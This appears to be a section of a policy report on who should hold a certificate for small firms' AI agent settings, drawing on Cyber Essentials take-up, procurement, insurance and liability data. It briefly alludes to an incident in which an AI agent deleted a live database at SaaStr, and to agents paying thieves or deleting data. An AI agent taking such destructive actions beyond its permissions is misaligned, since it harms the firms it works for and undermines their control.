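Two or three businesses shape what the twelve-person firm's bookkeeping agent can do. The supplier suggested an administrator role in its installation guide, and the firm let the agent pay invoices. If the firm uses a managed service provider, someone there probably did the setup. Any of these businesses could hold the certificate, but it should probably belong to the firm, which would reuse evidence from the others. However, the record of Cyber Essentials suggests that few small firms will apply unless a customer wants them to.

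### The supplier

A supplier can protect many customers with one change. Replit separated development and live databases for its users after the deletion at SaaStr, and Railway's new delay covers everyone who deletes data through its API. If the maker of the bookkeeping agent changed one line of its installation guide, every new customer would start with an ordinary role, whereas certifying customers would correct the same fault one firm at a time.

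There are also far fewer suppliers than customers. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 80% of deployments depend on three providers of underlying models. Many more companies build agents on those models, but a scheme could still reach them more easily than it could reach thousands of small offices.

However, a supplier's certificate can't cover a customer's settings, and it may not cover the product at all. Salesforce's *UK Cyber Essentials Certificate* (2025), for example, covers the company's own computers and accounts, not the agents its customers run. Anyone can find the certificate online and might mistake it for assurance about Agentforce, the company's agent product.

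### The deployer

The firm using the agent should hold the certificate, because only the firm can decide that its agent may pay the paper supplier but not the landlord. In a position paper with no field data, Koch and Wellbrock argue that a company can license a platform but can't outsource its knowledge of how its own invoices, customer exceptions and supplier negotiations work. The point is hard to dispute, since nobody outside the office knows, for example, that one supplier always invoices twice and corrects it a week later. The customer asking for proof also has a contract with the firm, not with the software vendor.

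The deployer's weakness is limited skill. According to FSB figures that CyberSmart cites, lack of know-how was a barrier for 29% of small businesses, up from 17% in 2023, and a fifth did not know where to start.

### The managed service provider

A managed service provider has the skill, and it repeats the same job for many clients. Some providers already hold a certificate. *AI drives changes to MSP certification* (Vizard, 2026) describes UCS 4.0, a new version of the industry association MSPAlliance's standard that now covers AI. Charles Weaver, who runs MSPAlliance, calls AI in providers' tools "a privileged actor". The standard requires providers to evaluate and approve AI services before using them, and named staff must review those services regularly until the provider retires them. Providers must also restrict access by role and keep evidence of approvals, system activity, configuration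 changes and withdrawn access.

Much of this overlaps with the ten-item checklist for agents, so a small firm could reasonably prefer a provider that meets UCS 4.0. But the standard has 72 requirements, and Vizard notes that nobody outside MSPAlliance seems to know how many providers have passed. Not every customer values certification, so providers can find its cost hard to justify.

A provider's certificate also wouldn't confirm how any particular client's agent is set up. If the twelve-person firm phones in December and asks the provider to raise its agent's payment limit to £5,000, the provider will probably do it.

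Relying on providers concentrates risk too. If a provider copies its settings to 40 clients, any mistake in them affects all 40, and a thief who steals the provider's administrator login may be able to reach every client. Cyber security agencies from five countries warned in 2022 that attacks on these companies were increasing. *Protecting Against Cyber Threats to Managed Service Providers and their Customers*, their joint advice published by CISA, tells both providers and customers to make sure the contract states who is responsible for each part of security. For an agent, the contract should name who may raise a limit, who does the weekly check and who answers calls at weekends.

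### Dividing the evidence

The firm could hold the certificate without producing all the evidence itself. Published supplier profiles, like the FSB's model cards, could provide some of it. CyberSmart suggests that these also cover a product's security settings, the actions it supports, what it logs and how its models change. The firm would remain responsible for its own settings.

| Subject | The supplier publishes once | The service provider can do | Only the firm can supply |
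|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Which roles exist and what each can change | Create the agent's account and export its permissions | A decision about what the task requires |
| Approval | Whether the product can hold an action until a person agrees | Switch the rule on | Someone who opens the invoices |
| Spending | Whether a setting stops the service or only sends an alert | Set the limit and try to exceed it | The amount it can afford to lose |
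| Action log | What the product records, and for how long | Store a copy that the agent can't change | The weekly check |
| Stopping | How to revoke connections and cancel waiting jobs | Stop the agent out of hours, if the contract covers it | Two people who have rehearsed it |
| Updates | Notice of new models, abilities and defaults | Test the limits again | A decision to keep, narrow or drop the agent |

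The firm's most dangerous mistake was the director's belief that an alert in the banking app was a spending limit. The spending row alone might have prevented this, and a profile from the bank could have made the difference clear.

A wrong profile would mislead every firm that relied on it, so the scheme's operator should test a few entries in each profile. The FSB wants the government to make such disclosures mandatory. Caterer Licensee's *Trust Gap Threatens £42bn AI Opportunity, FSB says* reports that some providers already publish the information, but not always consistently or where customers can easily find it. Better evidence may come from ETSI, the standards body behind EN 304 223. According to a government answer published by UK Parliament, work is under way on a method for assessing whether organizations conform to that standard.

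The company that sets up an agent should not also assess it. Ten of the 33 Cyber Essentials users that DSIT's evaluators interviewed said their certification body regularly gave them useful advice. Small firms need such advice, but a certification body that gives it has the same conflict of interest as AIUC.

### How many firms apply for Cyber Essentials

In early 2024, nearly ten years after the scheme began, about 31,000 organizations held Cyber Essentials. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* put that at fewer than 1% of the more than five million eligible organizations. The FSB found that 3% of small businesses held it in 2025.

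Take-up has grown since then. CyberSmart's *Cyber Essentials Statistics* (2026) compares the government's latest count, for the year to June 2026, with the number of businesses that have employees.

| Employees | Certificates issued | Share of businesses | A year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 | 16,555 | 1.4% | 1.2% |
| 10 to 49 | 16,237 | 7.4% | 6.2% |
| 50 to 249 | 9,151 | 23.8% | 20.2% |
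| 250 or more | 4,302 | 51.6% | 45.6% |
| All | 46,245 | 3.3% | 2.7% |

These shares are somewhat too high, because one organization can hold several certificates. They also leave out millions of businesses with no employees, which is the main reason they are so much higher than the 2024 figure. The government's total is 61,430, but it counts firms with Cyber Essentials Plus twice, once at each level. A minister's figure of 54,678 live certifications in October 2025 (Narayan, 2025) seems to count them twice too.

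If about 14,000 British businesses use agents, as the 2025 survey implies, an agent scheme with the same overall take-up of 3.3% would certify about 460 of them. The number of businesses with agents has probably grown since then, but the fees from 460 certificates a year would hardly pay for training assessors.

Many firms don't apply for Cyber Essentials because they have never heard of it. In DSIT's evaluation, only 26% of the uncertified organizations had heard of it before the survey, and about half of those had considered applying.

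### Why they apply, and why they leave

In DSIT's evaluation, 35% of users said they first certified mainly because a contract required it. DSIT's summary attributes this to government contracts, though the answer on the form didn't specify whose contract it was. Another 17% said a customer required it, and 19% wanted to reassure customers. Only 16% mainly wanted better security, and just 9% did among firms with fewer than ten staff.

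Applicants also give a reason each time they certify or renew, and those answers make certification look more voluntary. In the year to June 2026, 40% wanted to give customers confidence and 30% wanted to improve their security generally. About 29% had to certify because of a contract, regulator, insurer or grant. A firm that wants to reassure its customers may still be responding to pressure from them, as CyberSmart points out, so the share that certifies voluntarily is probably lower than these answers suggest.

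Most certified firms renew. CyberSmart estimates renewal by dividing each quarter's renewals by the certificates issued a year earlier, and the result has stayed between 85% and 90%. The lowest figure was for April to June 2026, just after the stricter rules on multi-factor authentication and updates took effect. The timing might be a coincidence, since the same quarter was also low in 2025.

Firms that let the certificate lapse often do so early. Of the 74 lapsed users in DSIT's survey, 53% had held it for only a year. The FSB blames cost and time for both low take-up and lapses. Users who spoke to DSIT's evaluators complained most about the cost of the changes they had to make. Some firms presumably also let the certificate lapse when the contract that required it ends.

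An agent scheme would face all these problems, and its rules would probably have to change faster. If a firm's agents and settings had stayed the same, the scheme could at least make renewal cheap by requiring only fresh exports and a short demonstration.

### Public contracts

Procurement has the strongest record of the available incentives. Since 2014 central government has required Cyber Essentials for contracts that involve personal information or certain IT products and services. It could require an agent certificate from contractors whose agents read government data or act in government systems.

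No such requirement is planned. DSIT considered one for its AI Management Essentials tool but abandoned the idea along with the tool. DSIT reports that respondents to its consultation on the tool suggested phasing the requirement in and adjusting it to the size of the firm or the value of the contract. Contract value would be a poor measure of the risk from agents, since a £5,000 contract to tidy a database may give an agent more dangerous access than a £500,000 contract for furniture.

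Procurement also can't reach most small firms. A hairdresser whose website agent moves appointments will probably never bid for a government contract.

### Large customers

Commercial contracts now lead to more Cyber Essentials certificates than government contracts do. According to CyberSmart, commercial contracts accounted for about 5,700 certificates in the year to June 2026, up 38% in two years, and government contracts for about 5,300, up 22%. Several of Britain's largest banks pledged in October 2024 to include Cyber Essentials in their supplier requirements, which may have contributed to the commercial increase.

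The government is now encouraging other companies to do the same. Signatories of its Cyber Resilience Pledge agree to check which of their suppliers are certified, and to require certification where the risk warrants it. CyberSmart, a founding signatory, suggests judging the pledge by whether more small firms get certified.

Many companies don't check their suppliers, though. Computer Weekly reports that only 28% of the medium-sized and large businesses in the government's longitudinal survey had formally assessed their suppliers in the past year. Even among Cyber Essentials users, only 15% require their suppliers to hold the certificate, and 51% neither require it nor plan to.

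A customer may want its own questionnaire completed as well as the certificate. Some certified firms told DSIT's evaluators that they still received long security forms. If large customers do the same with agent certification, a small firm will pay for a certificate that saves it no paperwork. A customer that requires the certificate should therefore delete the questions that the certificate already covers.

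### Insurance

Insurers have started to exclude AI from ordinary business policies, at least in the United States. *AI exclusions are spreading through commercial policies* (Recamara, 2026) reports that standard wording for removing generative AI from general liability cover has been available since January. It comes from the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy forms for American insurers. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) counted 2,369 records of such exclusions in force by August, though this isn't the number of firms that have lost cover. *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) warns that exclusions are reaching professional liability policies too, and that most policyholders haven't checked.

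In theory, this gives small firms a reason to certify, because an insurer could restore the cover for a firm that passes, or charge it less. In March 2026, the insurer HSB, part of Munich Re, announced AI liability cover for small and medium-sized businesses. It would pay for lawsuits over injury, property damage, and harm such as libel or copyright infringement. HSB gives the example of a customer whose kitchen floods after a shop's chatbot gives bad instructions for installing a dishwasher. The cover needed regulators' approval, and businesses can get it only through insurers that partner with HSB. In August, Rosanes still found no regulator-approved product that replaced the excluded cover.

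Even HSB's cover wouldn't help much with the losses that worry the twelve-person firm most, such as its agent paying a thief or deleting the customer list. Those losses are the firm's own, and HSB's announcement describes cover for claims by other people.

Insurers don't appear to have useful claims data on agents yet. Trout and colleagues explain that most of the risk sits inside cyber and liability policies that don't mention agents, so insurers don't price it separately or see it clearly. They propose a shared database of incidents. They also warn that agents change so quickly that past claims will be a poor guide to future ones, and suggest using test results in the meantime. Trout works for AIUC, which sells certificates and insurance for agents, so the proposal suits his employer. Erin Kenneally describes the same shortage of data in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026), though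 she also has a commercial interest, because her company aims to supply underwriters with evidence about AI risk.

Without that data, any discount an insurer offers for certification is a guess. The discount would also have to be large. If the firm pays £600 a year for cyber insurance, a 20% discount would save it £120, while the certificate costs about £800.

Insurance hasn't attracted many applicants either. Almost nobody in DSIT's survey had certified mainly to get the free £25,000 of cover that comes with Cyber Essentials, and only about 2% of certificates in the year to June 2026 went to firms whose insurer required one.

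### Legal protection

Texas offers small firms a different incentive. Senate Bill 2610, in force since September 2025, protects businesses with fewer than 250 employees from exemplary damages, which are extra damages meant to punish, if they have a suitable cyber security program at the time of a data breach. The people affected can still win ordinary compensation. A business with fewer than 20 employees needs simple measures such as password rules and staff training, while larger ones have to follow more demanding frameworks.

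The law doesn't require a certificate, but a business has to show that its program was in place at the time of the breach, and a dated certificate would be convenient evidence. The law's size bands are also worth copying.

Copying the law for agents would be harder in Britain. English courts rarely award exemplary damages, so protection from them is worth little. It is also often unclear who is liable when an agent causes harm, as the Melbourne gym case showed. A firm won't pay for protection from a claim it doesn't expect. The FSB has asked the government for rules on liability when AI tools make mistakes. If the government introduces them, they could let firms use a certificate as evidence of reasonable care.

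Certification shouldn't go so far as to block compensation. If a firm's agent sends a customer's prices to a competitor, the customer loses just as much whether or not the firm is certified. Strong legal protection would also attract firms that expect to need it, much as TRUSTe's seal attracted untrustworthy websites.

### Can it stay voluntary?

A voluntary certificate can become compulsory in practice, without a vote in Parliament, when customers require it in their contracts. Cyber Essentials users told DSIT's evaluators that, on average, a third of the contracts they had signed in the past year required the certificate. For a firm that earns most of its income from one customer, such a requirement is much like a law passed without consulting the firm.

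Some small firms would welcome more compulsion. The owner of one with fewer than ten staff complained to the evaluators that "asking nicely is not working". Joseph Jarnecki, a researcher at the defence think tank RUSI, told The Record that the government had offered many incentives and no penalties. But Jarnecki doubted that making Cyber Essentials mandatory for every organization would justify the cost of enforcement. The case for a mandatory agent certificate is weaker still, since nobody has yet shown that one would prevent losses.

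The government could limit the pressure by publishing a standard contract clause. The clause would require the certificate only where a supplier's agent can reach the customer's data, money or systems, and would let the supplier show in another way that it has the same controls. Private customers could ignore the clause, but the government could at least use it in its own contracts.

### Would it shut out the smallest firms?

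Large employers are about 36 times as likely to hold Cyber Essentials as firms with fewer than ten staff, partly because of price. An agent certificate would cost a sole trader about £600 to £730, compared with £60 to £70 per person for the twelve-person firm. This assumes that the sole trader pays the lower Cyber Essentials fee for firms with fewer than ten staff and has the same demonstration and spot checks as the twelve-person firm.

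A free toolkit would help firms that want the protection but don't need to prove it, though firms whose customers require a certificate by contract would still need one. The NCSC already has a toolkit for cyber security, the Cyber Action Toolkit, which gives each firm a short list of tasks and tracks its progress. In the NCSC's own research with 2,500 users, the toolkit encouraged more action than static guidance did. Cyber Essentials applicants can also book a free 30-minute call with an approved adviser (*Government urges businesses to adopt Cyber Essentials*, 2026). An adviser could cover much of the agent checklist in that time, starting with a second bank account and a separate login.

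Vouchers would help firms pay for the certificate. Paying half of an £800 certificate for 1,000 firms would cost £400,000. Some of that money would go to firms that would have certified anyway, so the vouchers should be limited to firms with fewer than ten staff or those certifying for the first time. If a voucher covers only the first year, many firms may let their certificates lapse after that. There would still be some benefit, because a firm that lets its certificate lapse may well keep the second bank account.

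Phased entry would give small firms time to prepare. For the first two years, the scheme could offer the questionnaire as a free private check and issue certificates only to firms whose agents can make payments, delete data or write to outsiders. Public buyers could accept a live demonstration instead of a certificate from any firm with fewer than ten staff. But a three-person firm's agent can lose a customer's data as easily as a large firm's can, so the demonstration has to cover the same limits as the certificate.

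### Would it favor large suppliers?

Relying on profiles could push firms towards large suppliers, much as requiring AIUC-1 would, because a small software maker may not have the staff to fill in the profiles. CyberSmart warns against letting a scheme become a list of favored vendors, and wants the scheme to factor in how easily a firm can take its data elsewhere.

The profile should therefore be a short form, free to complete, with the same questions for every supplier, and no supplier should need a certificate to complete it. If a product has no profile, the firm should be able to demonstrate the setting instead, for example by showing that the agent's account can't delete a record. Products would then pass or fail on their permission settings, regardless of the supplier's size.
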